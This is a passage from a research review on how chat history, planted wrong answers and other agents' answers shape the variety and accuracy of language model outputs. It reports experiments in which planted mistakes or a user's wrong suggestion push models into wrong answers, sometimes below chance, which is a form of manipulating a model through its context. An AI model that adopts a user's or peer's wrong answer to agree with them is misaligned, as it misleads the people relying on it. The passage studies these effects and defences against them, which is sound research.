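The wrong answers were picked at random from the incorrect options, so they were often ones the model rarely chose. Under the urn model, one or two copies of a rare answer should make a firm model more varied before further copies make it less so. The averages instead fell from the start, which suggests that two copies were usually enough to get these models past the stage of increased variety. After ten repeats, between 75% and 99% of each model's mistakes matched the planted one, compared with a third expected by chance.

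Qwen3 4B's average accuracy across six multiple-choice tests fell accordingly, from 65% with no history to 59% after one planted mistake and 49% after five. On GPQA, it fell from 41% to 15%, which is worse than guessing.

The commercial models were also vulnerable. On questions about the geometry of shapes, two copies of a wrong number lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 46% to 17%, but Claude's only from 85% to 79%. On open-ended tasks, by contrast, Claude lost much more variety than GPT-4.1. Claude may copy less when it can check the answer, so a model's resistance to planted errors is a poor predictor of how varied its stories or slogans will be.

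Nam and colleagues also report that a model's initial skill offers little protection. GPT-4.1's results fit this claim, since its accuracy on individual geometry questions with and without planted errors correlated at only 0.13. For Gemini the correlation was 0.73, so the questions it handled well without planted errors were mostly the ones it handled well with them.

In one experiment, putting an answer in the chat history may have made the models' answers more varied. The researchers asked the models for a yes or no on 56 disputed claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their staff. Without a history, the models gave their less common answer about 3% of the time. Two earlier turns with that answer raised the figure to 28%, and a user who strongly believed that answer raised the figure to 18%. If every claim had split 28 to 72, the entropy per claim would have risen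 from about 0.2 bits to 0.86. But the published averages would also fit if the models had always given the less common answer on 28% of the claims and never on the rest, which would leave no variety in the answers to any claim.

### From planted histories to ordinary chats

The largest losses of diversity in these experiments come from an unusual context, since people seldom ask the same question five times and get the same reply each time. A normal chat contains new requests and varied replies, so its history looks less like a set of examples to copy, though earlier replies could still influence later ones.

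The user-suggestion condition does not show whether authorship matters either, because in the open-ended test the suggested text is still the model's own earlier answer. The conditions differ in who presents the answer, how it is worded and how often it appears, which is once in the user's message but two or five times in the model's own turns. The greater narrowing after five repeats could therefore come entirely from the repetition.

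There is one comparison with equal numbers. On the six multiple-choice tests, Nam and colleagues gave three small models a single wrong answer, presented either as the model's earlier reply or as the user's view:

| Model | Average accuracy, no mistake | One mistake in the model's turn | One mistake from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41% | 24% | 21% |
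| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 59% | 50% |

All three models lost more accuracy when the mistake came from the user than when it came from their own earlier turn. This suggests that a model's own turn has no special influence when it appears only once, although the wording also differed between the two conditions and the outcome measured was accuracy rather than diversity.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. They labelled each reply with the tactics it used, such as giving advice, asking a question or validating a feeling. A tactic used in one reply had a 0.50 to 0.56 chance of appearing in the next, compared with 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of conversations. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, was nearly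 the same for both groups (0.86 for the models and 0.87 for people), so it did not detect the models' greater repetition of tactics.

Some of that repetition would occur even if the history had no influence. The models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies, so advice would often follow advice even if each reply were independent. Zhan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a tactic appeared when the previous reply had not used it. The difference between this rate and the repetition rate was small for people and large for the models. But a user who wants practical help will want it throughout a conversation, which could produce a large difference without any copying. Finding out whether the history causes the repetition would require comparing responses to the same requests with and without the earlier replies.

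The same problem arises when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a small model on maths problems with one attempt each, then let it try again after each mistake. In about 70% of cases where it failed five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time. The model may have been copying its earlier answers, or it may have become so sure of one answer that it would have repeated it without seeing them. Two independent answers to the same problem match with probability at least 2 to the power −H, where H is the entropy of the model's answers in bits. If the entropy is only 0.5 bits, two answers match at least about 71% of the time with no history at all.

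### Training on planted errors

To remedy the mistakes, Nam and colleagues propose putting wrong answers in the context during training and rewarding the model for answering correctly anyway. They trained three small models this way on multiple-choice questions. When the test contexts contained three copies of a wrong answer, accuracy was on average 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. When the contexts contained a user's wrong suggestion, it was 60% higher.

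Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes lowered accuracy. On a set of school science questions with wrong suggestions from the user, Qwen2.5 3B scored 72% before training, 14% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92% after training with planted errors.

The training helped less when the mistakes were the models' own. Qwen3 4B reached 54% on GPQA after three attempts in a row, both before and after training. Nam and colleagues explain that their method protects what a model can already do but does not teach it to solve harder problems.

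They scored the method only on accuracy, which is a poor measure of diversity. A model that ignores a wrong answer and always picks the right one is more accurate but no more varied. It is also unclear how to apply the method to most open-ended requests, because they have no single correct answer to reward.

Gemma 2 2B may have learned to avoid any answer it sees in its context. After the training, it scored 14% on GPQA with no earlier answer in the context and 34% with three copies of a wrong one. A model that ruled out that answer and guessed among the other three options would score 33%. The Qwen models did not show this pattern. In open-ended writing, such a habit would push a model away from good earlier outputs as much as bad ones.

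A training reward can target variety directly. Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward for a series of attempts:

penalty = λ × (1 − E / T)

T is the number of attempts, E is the number of distinct answers among them and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.8λ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones. The full method, which also gives quicker solutions a higher reward, is designed to find a correct answer sooner, and it encourages variety for that purpose.

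Zhan and colleagues reward a model for using a different mix of tactics from its previous reply, but only in combination with a score for empathy. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this cut the reuse of tactics from one reply to the next by 26.3%. This result shows greater within-run diversity, but not whether conversations would vary more between users, since the model could learn one sequence of tactics and follow it with everyone.

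### Removing the model's past replies

A simpler remedy is to leave the model's earlier replies out of the context. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried several versions of this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, on 350 real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. One version replaced each past reply with a one-sentence summary, one kept only the last exchange, and one kept the user's messages but replaced each reply with a placeholder. A fourth deleted the whole history. Another model, GPT-5, compared the resulting answers with those written from the full conversation.

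Summaries often matched or beat the full history, and the last exchange alone was often enough. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. Shortened histories worked well partly because 36.4% of the later requests did not depend on the earlier conversation.

In the main experiment, the past replies came from the chatbots in the original conversations, so the models were mostly seeing other models' outputs. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each model's own replies in the history, two of the four models did better without those replies. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 4B, still produced higher-quality responses with the full history.

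The researchers also looked for cases where something from an earlier reply had spoiled a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later told the model to switch to another. The model kept a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug. A language model checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged such a problem in 104 of them (14.3%).

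To rule out the length of the history as the cause, Huang and colleagues took 96 flagged replies from the three most common types, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 problems disappeared, which shows that length alone does not produce them. However, the test was bound to favour that result, because an error cannot carry over from a reply that has been removed. Some problems might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

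Software agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, seem to benefit from less history too. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents imitate their own previous actions more as the context grows, and so explore less. It also reports better results in eight test environments from managing the context and training the model to prefer the actions it would choose with a shorter context. However, cutting the history can also remove the agent's record of what it has already tried.

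Neither study of shorter histories measured how varied a model's answers were. Removing past replies should undo most of the narrowing that Nam and colleagues found, because the model no longer has the text it was copying. But the model also needs those replies to avoid repeating itself. If a user asks for ten trees one at a time and a placeholder hides each reply, nothing in the chat shows that the model has already answered "oak". A model that independently answers "oak" 95% of the time would give ten oaks in about 60% of chats.

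## Earlier answers shown with a request for a new one

Keeping a model's past replies in the chat can also make it less repetitive if the request calls for something new. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each question 30 times in two ways. In the first, independent sampling, they started a new chat every time. In the second, they repeated the question in identical words within a single chat, so the model could see its earlier answers. The researchers shuffled the answer options every time, because models often favour a particular position in a list, and ran the procedure ten times per question.

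### Random picks and stated preferences

The 36 questions cover nine topics, with four versions for each. The four digit questions ask a model to generate a random digit, name the digit it prefers, identify the only even prime (easy), and give the 50th decimal digit of pi (hard). GPT-4o gave 7 as its random digit about 70% of the time when asked in separate chats, but gave each digit about 10% of the time when asked repeatedly in a single chat, where it could see its earlier answers.

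The table shows GPT-4o's average results across topics. The favourite is the answer it gave most often in separate chats:

| Type of question | Favourite's share, separate chats | Favourite's share, one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Hard, one correct answer | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Preference or opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Most questions had four options, so 0.29 is close to an even spread. Raising the temperature had less effect. At 1.5, GPT-4o still answered 7 about 40% of the time in separate chats.

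Vo and colleagues define the B-score of an answer a as the drop in its share:

B(a) = P(a in separate chats) − P(a in one chat)

For random choices, the B-score of the favourite answer averaged 0.41 across the eight models and was positive for all of them. Over all question types, the average B-score was almost the same after 10 turns (0.23) as after 30 (0.22), so the answers must have spread out early in the chat.

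Models almost always answered the easy questions correctly, both in separate chats and in a single chat, so repeating a question does not by itself make them change their answer. The wording of the request matters more. When asked to choose randomly between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, GPT-4o favoured Biden in separate chats but split its picks about evenly in a single chat. When asked which of the same two it would vote for, it chose Biden nearly every time in both settings.

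A likely reason is that people expect random choices to vary and preferences to stay the same. Thirty identical "random" picks look wrong, so a request for randomness favours reading the earlier answers as a list. Someone whose favourite digit is 7 will normally say 7 again a minute later, and the human text a model is trained on includes examples of this. The figure for opinion questions still fell somewhat, from 0.89 to 0.68, perhaps because a user who keeps asking seems to want a different answer.

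Vo and colleagues suggest that an answer a model keeps favouring when asked repeatedly in a single chat may be a genuine preference. But a model that copied its first answer would also keep repeating it. When Nam and colleagues inserted a model's less common verdict on disputed claims into the chat history, the model gave that verdict far more often, so at least part of the consistency probably comes from copying.

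The spread of answers on hard questions is also ambiguous. Vo and colleagues interpret it as reconsideration, which might lead a model to a better answer. It could equally be guessing, since a model that does not know the 50th digit of pi can try the options one by one. More variety is usually welcome in stories or slogans, but at most one of the answers to a question like this is right.

### How much of the history a model needs

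Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested whether a model needs to see all its earlier picks to spread out its new ones. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick digits from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The prompt included either all of the model's earlier picks or only the last one.

The digits appeared about equally often when the model saw the full history of draws. When it saw only the last draw, some digits remained far more common than others, and the correlation between draws changed sign with each additional step between them, as it would if high and low digits alternated. This pattern is consistent with a model avoiding the digit it has just drawn and choosing a favourite from the rest. Showing one earlier answer can therefore prevent an immediate repeat without producing much variety over a longer run.

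Even with the full history, each digit tended to differ from the previous ones more than chance would predict, as in the gambler's fallacy. This effect lasted for up to ten draws. It may not matter to someone who wants a varied list, but it would distort a simulation of dice or coin flips. The history also helped much less when the model had to draw from a bell curve, where some values should be more common than others.

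Assistant training seems to create much of the imbalance that the history corrects. Gu and colleagues measured the probability that two versions of Olmo 3 gave each digit with no history and no reasoning beforehand. The assistant version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while the version without assistant training gave it 13% and gave no digit more than 14%.

Many applications cannot share a history between calls. In another test, Gemini models acted as a security agent that had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the agent's habits will target the server it inspects least. If the agent chose perfectly evenly, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 independent calls, all three models chose so unevenly that the attacker would have succeeded at least 96% of the time. A record of past choices might fix this, but each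 call would then have to wait for the previous one.

A model can also write all its answers in one reply. The earlier answers are then in the reply instead of the prompt, but they influence the next token in the same way. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked models for random numbers from a range of statistical distributions, either in one batch or through a separate request for each number. With one batch, the best of 11 models passed a statistical test for 40% of the distributions, and the median model passed for 7%. With separate requests, ten of the 11 failed for every distribution.

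Longer answers show a similar pattern. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, compared independent sampling with two alternatives: having the model list all the answers in one reply, and having it write them one at a time with the earlier ones in the context. With the same budget, both alternatives gave more varied answers than independent sampling, at comparable quality.

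### Asking for a different answer

Users who want an alternative usually say so. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested this with 100 requests that have many good answers, such as a riddle, a capital city in Africa or a name for a grey filly. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro each produced eight answers per request in four ways:

- The same request in eight separate chats.
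- Eight paraphrases of the request, each in a separate chat.
- Separate chats with an added instruction to be "a producer of unique answers".
- One chat, in which the user asked for a different answer each time and all earlier answers stayed in view.

The researchers counted two answers as distinct if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Its labels matched theirs on roughly three-quarters of the other 100 (the paper gives both 71% and 79%).

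Paraphrasing and the instruction to be unique helped only slightly. The single chat clearly worked best. With it, all three models roughly matched the variety of eight people who had answered the same requests, and GPT-4o and Gemini beat the people on a score that combines novelty with quality. By comparison, ten independent answers from these models contained only two to three distinct ones on average across the full set of requests.

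Asking for novelty therefore did little when the model could not see earlier answers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of showing those answers, though, because the instructions also differed. "Give me a different answer" is a more specific request than "be unique" when there is an earlier answer to differ from.

The match with people is less impressive because the eight human answers came from eight people, whereas the model's all came from one chat. If eight users each opened a chat and read only the first reply, they would be getting independent samples and would see much the same answers. The people were also the paper's own authors, who all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

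Some requests also allow far more than eight answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models 100 times to write about a famous physicist. The models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, and most often chose Einstein. When asked for several answers at once, or for alternatives in follow-up turns, the models gave more names and ideas but still missed a large part of the possible answers.

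### A second round of ideas

In a long chat, the history, the number of turns and the instruction all change together. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) used a simpler two-round design in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12 prompts: four for eight-sentence stories, five for unusual uses of everyday objects and three for slogans of up to six words. For each model and prompt, they first collected 150 independent answers. They then made 150 new calls, each with one or more of those answers in the context, and measured how varied the new answers were.

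In the simplest version, each new call contained one first-round answer, described in the prompt as the model's own. A second version added another first-round answer, attributed to "another agent", and a third added two, attributed to "two other agents". A fourth version gave all 150 calls the same three answers, again attributed to other agents. These were the most central first-round answer and two that were far from it and from each other.

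Every version came with a neutral instruction, which asked for a response that was "novel and appropriate for the task", and a divergent one, which also asked the model to make its response stand out from others.

The main measure is the average embedding distance between two answers. The researchers also divided the answers to each prompt into 12 or 15 regions of meaning and computed the entropy over them, on a scale from 0 (all in one region) to 1 (spread evenly over all of them). The table gives averages across models and tasks:

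| What the new call contained | Distance, neutral | Distance, divergent | Entropy, neutral | Entropy, divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Own answer | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Own answer and one other | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Own answer and two others | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Same three answers for every call | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
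| A planned direction, no earlier answer | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Each figure is also an average over random subsets of the pool, ranging in size from one answer to all 150. This averaging hardly affects the distances but lowers the entropies, because a small subset cannot cover many regions.

A single earlier answer raised the average distance by a third, from 0.36 to 0.48, even under the neutral instruction. When models had their own earlier answer in the context, about seven new answers were enough, on average, to match the entropy of 150 independent ones.

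These results are the opposite of what Nam and colleagues found with repeated answers. The choice of models cannot explain this, because both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models whose answers narrowed most when one answer appeared five times in the chat. But the contexts were very different. Nam and colleagues repeated the question and answer without asking for anything new, while Ibrahim and colleagues showed each answer once and ended the prompt with a request for "one new response".

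### What the second round leaves open

Even the neutral version asks for a new response. The experiment has no condition in which a model sees an earlier answer and simply receives the task again, so we cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.36 to 0.48 comes from the earlier answer alone. The words "one new response" probably mattered a good deal, because they suggest that the model should not repeat the answer above them.

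The divergent instruction had a smaller effect than the earlier answers did. Without any earlier answer, it raised the distance by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude. With each model's own earlier answer in the context, it raised the distance by 0.03 on average, and entropy barely changed. Perhaps most of the possible shift had already happened under the neutral instruction.

The answers labeled as coming from "other agents" were further samples from the same model. Adding one to the model's own answer changed the distance by less than 0.01 under the neutral instruction, and adding two raised it by about 0.01. A second or third sample evidently added little to the first. The result does not show how text from another model would affect the distance.

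It also does not measure the effect of the label, because every call with one or two peer answers included the model's own answer too, so the number of texts changed along with the attribution. A fair test would show all models the same single answer and change only the name attached to it.

The way anchors are distributed across calls also matters. Suppose a model gives idea A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%, and that it always avoids the idea it sees and otherwise keeps its usual preferences. If every call shows A, the new answers are 75% B and 25% C. If each call shows a different first-round answer, most calls avoid A, but some avoid B or C and return to A:

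| Anchors | A | B | C | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15% | 5% | 66.5% |
| A in every call | 0% | 75% | 25% | 62.5% |
| A different first-round answer in each call | 18% | 61% | 21% | 44.7% |

A shared anchor moves the whole pool to the next most common idea, while separate anchors push the answers in different directions. The closest comparison in the experiment is between the two versions that showed three answers per call. Their distances were similar under the neutral instruction (0.49 with separate groups and 0.47 with shared anchors), but entropy was 0.64 with separate groups and 0.52 with shared anchors. Matching the entropy of 150 independent answers took about 19 answers with shared anchors and 7 with separate ones.

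The divergent instruction even lowered both measures slightly when all calls shared the same anchors. Answers that must all move further from the same three texts may end up closer to one another. The two versions also differed in how the researchers selected and labelled the anchors, so sharing may not explain the whole gap.

When each call has its own anchor, the answers come from separate histories, so the pool measures between-run diversity. With shared anchors, it measures diversity among answers with the same history. Diversity was higher than under independent sampling in both cases, but sharing a single set of examples lost much of the possible gain.

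### Planning the directions in advance

The last row of the results comes from a method that shows the model no earlier answers, which Ibrahim and colleagues call semantic direction stratification. One planning call asks the model for five broad, clearly different directions for the task. The directions must concern content, not tone or format, and must not name a specific answer. Each direction then goes into 30 of the 150 calls, which can all run at the same time.

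Under the neutral instruction, this method gave an average distance of 0.51, slightly more than any version with earlier answers. Its entropy was lower than with separate anchors (0.57 compared with 0.62 to 0.64). When both methods used the divergent instruction, answers were on average farther from their nearest neighbour in the pool with peer answers than with planned directions. Calls that share a direction are not shown each other's answers, so two of them can still produce the same idea.

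The results also varied by model. Compared with independent answers under the neutral instruction, the distance rose as follows when the models also had the divergent instruction:

| Model | Planned directions | Best version with peer answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.253 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.128 |

The main advantage of planning over showing peer answers is that it uses fewer tokens. For GPT-5.4, planned directions with the divergent instruction used 1.61 times as many tokens as plain independent sampling. The version with two peer answers used 3.71 times as many, because it generates a first round and then feeds three answers into every call of the second. Adding only the divergent instruction to independent calls used about 10% more tokens than the baseline, but increased variety much less.

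This calculation includes the work of generating the first round and assumes those answers have no other use. A team that already has a set of answers would only need to generate the second round, and could keep both sets. Planning is more efficient for a team that starts with no answers.

Greater variety did not reduce quality on the automatic scores the researchers used. The divergent instruction raised the quality of independent answers by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations. GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored highest with two peer answers, and Claude scored highest with planned directions. However, no people rated the ideas, and the slogan score mainly measured how rare a slogan's phrases were among the other slogans, which is close to measuring diversity again.

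Planning is technically also a form of self-conditioning, because the model wrote the directions that appear in the later calls, but those directions don't include a finished answer. A direction such as "uses in the garden" gives the model a topic without wording or details to copy.

### Ten ideas in a row

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compared 99 people with 99 GPT-4o sessions, each proposing ten fitness products one at a time. Every new request to the model asked for "1 new idea" and included all its earlier ideas as chat history. The researchers later repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

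To avoid mistaking different wording for different content, they had a language model assign each idea one fitness goal, one psychological need and one product form, from 28 categories in total. The first idea therefore covers three categories, and each later idea can add at most three more.

GPT-4o added an average of 1.02 new categories per idea, the same as people. Deng and colleagues call this slow growth "fixation", a psychology term for early ideas constraining later ones. But growth would slow even if early ideas had no influence, because categories run out and popular ones recur by chance. Isolating the influence of earlier ideas requires a comparison with ideas generated without any, such as the first ideas of separate sessions.

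The table makes that comparison. The figures for a single session are estimates, which add nine times the average growth to the three categories of the first idea:

| Ideator | Ten first ideas from ten sessions | Ten ideas from one session (estimate) | All 100 ideas from ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 12 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 12 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | 11 | 16.4 |
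| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 | 12 | 16.3 |

Ten people with one idea each cover a wider range than one person with ten ideas, but the models showed the opposite pattern. The difference was most extreme for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its first ideas were so alike that ten of them covered only 4.2 categories, barely more than the three in a single idea, while one session covered about 12. Seeing earlier ideas therefore widened these models' range relative to independent sampling, though fixation may still have limited it.

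The last column shows that ten people together covered more than twice as many categories as one person, while ten GPT-4o sessions together covered only about 1.5 times as many as one session. Within a session, GPT-4o moves away from its earlier ideas, but the history does not stop separate sessions from covering largely the same categories.

Deng and colleagues tried to make the sessions differ by giving each one a persona from a large public collection, such as a college student who enjoys Zumba. With these personas, ten first ideas from GPT-4o covered 14.1 categories, almost as many as ten first ideas from people. But growth within a session fell from 1.02 to 0.88 categories per idea. The persona stays in the context throughout, so it seems to draw every idea towards the same character. Well-known fitness entrepreneurs worked less well as personas for GPT-4o, perhaps because they have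 too much in common.

To get a wider range of ideas in each session, the researchers had GPT-4o write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then expand them into full ideas, all in one reply. Growth rose to 1.35 categories per idea. When GPT-4o instead revised ten finished ideas from the original chats, growth was only 1.11. Much of the benefit may come from comparing the ideas while they are still short, before there is much detail to copy. A similar procedure did not change people's growth rate.

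Personas and revision together gave the most varied results. In 83 sessions, GPT-4o produced 240 distinct combinations of goal, need and form, while 83 people working without the revision step produced 196.

A list of earlier answers that helps when it holds ten ideas may stop helping as it grows. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, batches of random numbers fit their target distribution steadily worse as they grew beyond about 1,000 numbers. Product ideas are much longer than numbers, so a list of them would fill the context with far fewer items.

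## Answers from other models

People often combine several models, hoping to get more varied answers. They can pool answers that the models wrote independently, or use peer-conditioning, in which models are shown one another's answers before they write. Pooling can only collect differences that the models already have, whereas peer-conditioning can change what each model writes. Ibrahim and colleagues' two-round experiment tested neither method, because its "other agents" were the same model.

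### Pooling independent answers

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, tested pooling on ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. Each model wrote 2,000 ideas in batches of 100, and the researchers drew 100 of them at random. For the pool, they drew 25 ideas from each of four models made by different companies. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average pairwise embedding similarity:

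| Source of the 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of the four models below | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

The pool was not significantly less diverse than the students' ideas. However, it was only 0.007 more diverse than GPT-4 Turbo's ideas, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

These scores also imply that two ideas from different models were only slightly further apart, on average, than two ideas from the same model. In a pool with 25 ideas from each of four models, 1,200 of the 4,950 pairs come from the same model and 3,750 from two different models. The four models' own scores average 0.736, so a pool score of 0.763 means that ideas from different models were about 0.77 apart on average. Pooling here mainly protected against picking a repetitive model. The most repetitive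 one in the study, o3-mini, scored 0.495 and repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

A single model can achieve nearly the same diversity with varied prompts. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o a different random persona in each of 20 sessions, its diversity score rose from 0.679 to 0.757.

The pool also benefited from self-conditioning, because each model could see the ideas it had already written in a batch. When GPT-4o wrote only one idea per session, its diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.452. Deng and colleagues likewise found that the first ideas of separate sessions are very similar. Mixing models from different companies might increase diversity more for single ideas than it did for batches, which were already varied, but the pooling test used only batches.

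### The same text with and without names

When a model reads someone else's answer, it could react to the words, to how often they appear or to the name attached to them. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated these effects with questions from three benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which covers common false beliefs, MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 500 questions from each in one to three sentences. Each model then answered the same question again under several conditions:

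| Second prompt | Compare with | Effect isolated |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | The first answer | Answering twice |
| The question and other answer text, as plain reference | The question alone | Content |
| The same text six times, without names | One copy | Repetition |
| Six named people who give that answer | Six unnamed copies | Attribution |
| The same, with a title such as "team leader" for one person | Six people without titles | Authority |

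The researchers took the peer answers from the benchmarks' answer options rather than from another model's output, and attributed them to invented people. The experiment therefore tests the effect of labeling an answer as another person's, not another model's.

To measure how far the models adopted a wrong answer, a separate classifier estimated the probability that each new answer supported it. The table shows the averages when the text came from named people:

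| Answers shown | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| Six correct | 9.0% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Three correct, three wrong | 17.5% | 15.9% | 17.2% |
| Six wrong | 32.6% | 32.5% | 35.0% |

Six wrong answers more than doubled support for the wrong claim, but a mixed group of answers had little effect. Peers who disagree may therefore shift a model towards any one answer much less than a unanimous group does. The comparison is with no text, so these rates combine the effects of content, repetition and names.

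Guerra and colleagues conclude that wrong peers mislead models more than correct peers help them. But support for the wrong claim was already low, so correct peers had little room to help on this measure. On TruthfulQA, correct peers had the larger effect on embedding similarity. They raised the answers' similarity to the correct answer from 0.622 to 0.710, while wrong peers lowered it to 0.602. The models may have borrowed wording from correct peers even when their own answers were already right.

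To separate the effects of repetition and names, the researchers had language models rate the new answers for truthfulness from 1 to 5, without seeing the peer text. The table shows how much each element changed the average rating:

| Element | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Attribution to people | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Authority | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

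Attribution had the largest effect, which suggests that a label can matter even when the content stays the same. But attribution combines several features, including the names, the conversational wording and the apparent number of speakers.

The near-zero effect of repetition is weaker evidence because the ratings appear to average over correct, mixed and wrong peer answers. If repetition pulled models towards whatever they saw, it would raise ratings in some cases and lower them in others, and the changes could cancel out. A large effect of authority barely showed in the average rating on TruthfulQA, where giving one of six wrong peers a title raised support for the wrong claim from 25.5% to 39.7% but changed the average by only 0.03. The experiment therefore does not contradict Nam and colleagues' finding that repeating an answer in the chat history greatly increases copying.

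Text by another author can influence a model's style as well as its claims. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models continue dialogues from films, radio interviews and language-learning material. In 38 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the models reused significantly more words from the previous turn than the original human replies did. Models with assistant training generally matched their context less closely, although they repeated names more often. The previous turns came from people, so this study too did not test how models respond to other models' text.

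### How the judge changes the result

Guerra and colleagues also asked judges to rate the same answers twice, once without the peer text and once with it. Any systematic difference between the two ratings comes from the judge, because the answer does not change. They summarised this difference with a coefficient, γ, which is positive if seeing the peer text raises a judge's ratings when the peers are correct and lowers them when the peers are wrong.

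On TruthfulQA, γ was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and negative for the other four judges, ranging from −0.10 for GPT-4o to −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B. The peers' influence on the answers would therefore look larger than in a blind rating if Mistral were the judge, and smaller if Gemma were.

The judges often disagreed even without the peer text. Agreement among the four open models was 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without an answer key, they rated known correct answers only 1.59 points higher than known wrong ones, compared with 3.30 points with one. The largest attribution effect, 0.15 points, is about a tenth of the 1.59-point gap.

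An experiment on convergence should therefore hide the peer text from its judges and report each judge's results separately. This matters more for open-ended writing, which has no answer key to check the judges against.

### Whether peers add variety

A different model may supply a rare answer that makes the recipient's later answers more varied, as the single "maple" does in the urn example. But if two models are shown each other's answers, they may also become more alike.

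Suppose model X answers "oak" 80% of the time and "maple" 20%, while model Y does the reverse. When either model sees an answer, it copies it half the time and otherwise follows its usual preferences. The table shows how often the two models' next answers match:

| What the two models read | X and Y | Two copies of X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 68% |
| Each other's first answer | 50% | 68% |
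| The same first answer, from either model at random | 58% | 76% |

Reading Y's answers makes X's answers more varied. Two answers from X match 68% of the time if X reads nothing, but only 50% of the time if each follows a separate answer from Y. This gives more variety to someone who uses only X, but less to someone who takes one answer from each model, because X and Y now match more often. A large pool of answers from many such exchanges would still be half oak and half maple.

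Two copies of the same model gain nothing from exchanging answers in this example. Real models already give similar answers independently, so many real pairs are probably closer to two copies than to X and Y. In either case, showing both models the same text makes their answers match more often, because the text shifts their answers in the same direction.

Wang and Pang (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, studied shared text on a larger scale by connecting a network of models to a retrieval database that stood in for the Internet and analysing how the models' outputs converged. Earlier research on model collapse had mostly considered a single model. If a search returns the same documents to every model, the database acts like the shared answer in the table. Returning different documents to each model could keep their outputs more different from one another.

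*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the standard procedure for debates between models. Each model first answers independently. In every later round, each model sees all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and revises its answer. A majority vote then decides the final answer.

A debate usually ends with one result, so measuring the diversity of results requires many separate debates. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics, and an editor turned each discussion into one research proposal. The participants differed in the roles their prompts gave them, such as "The Skeptic". Such roles can change what a model writes, but they don't give it another model's training or preferences.

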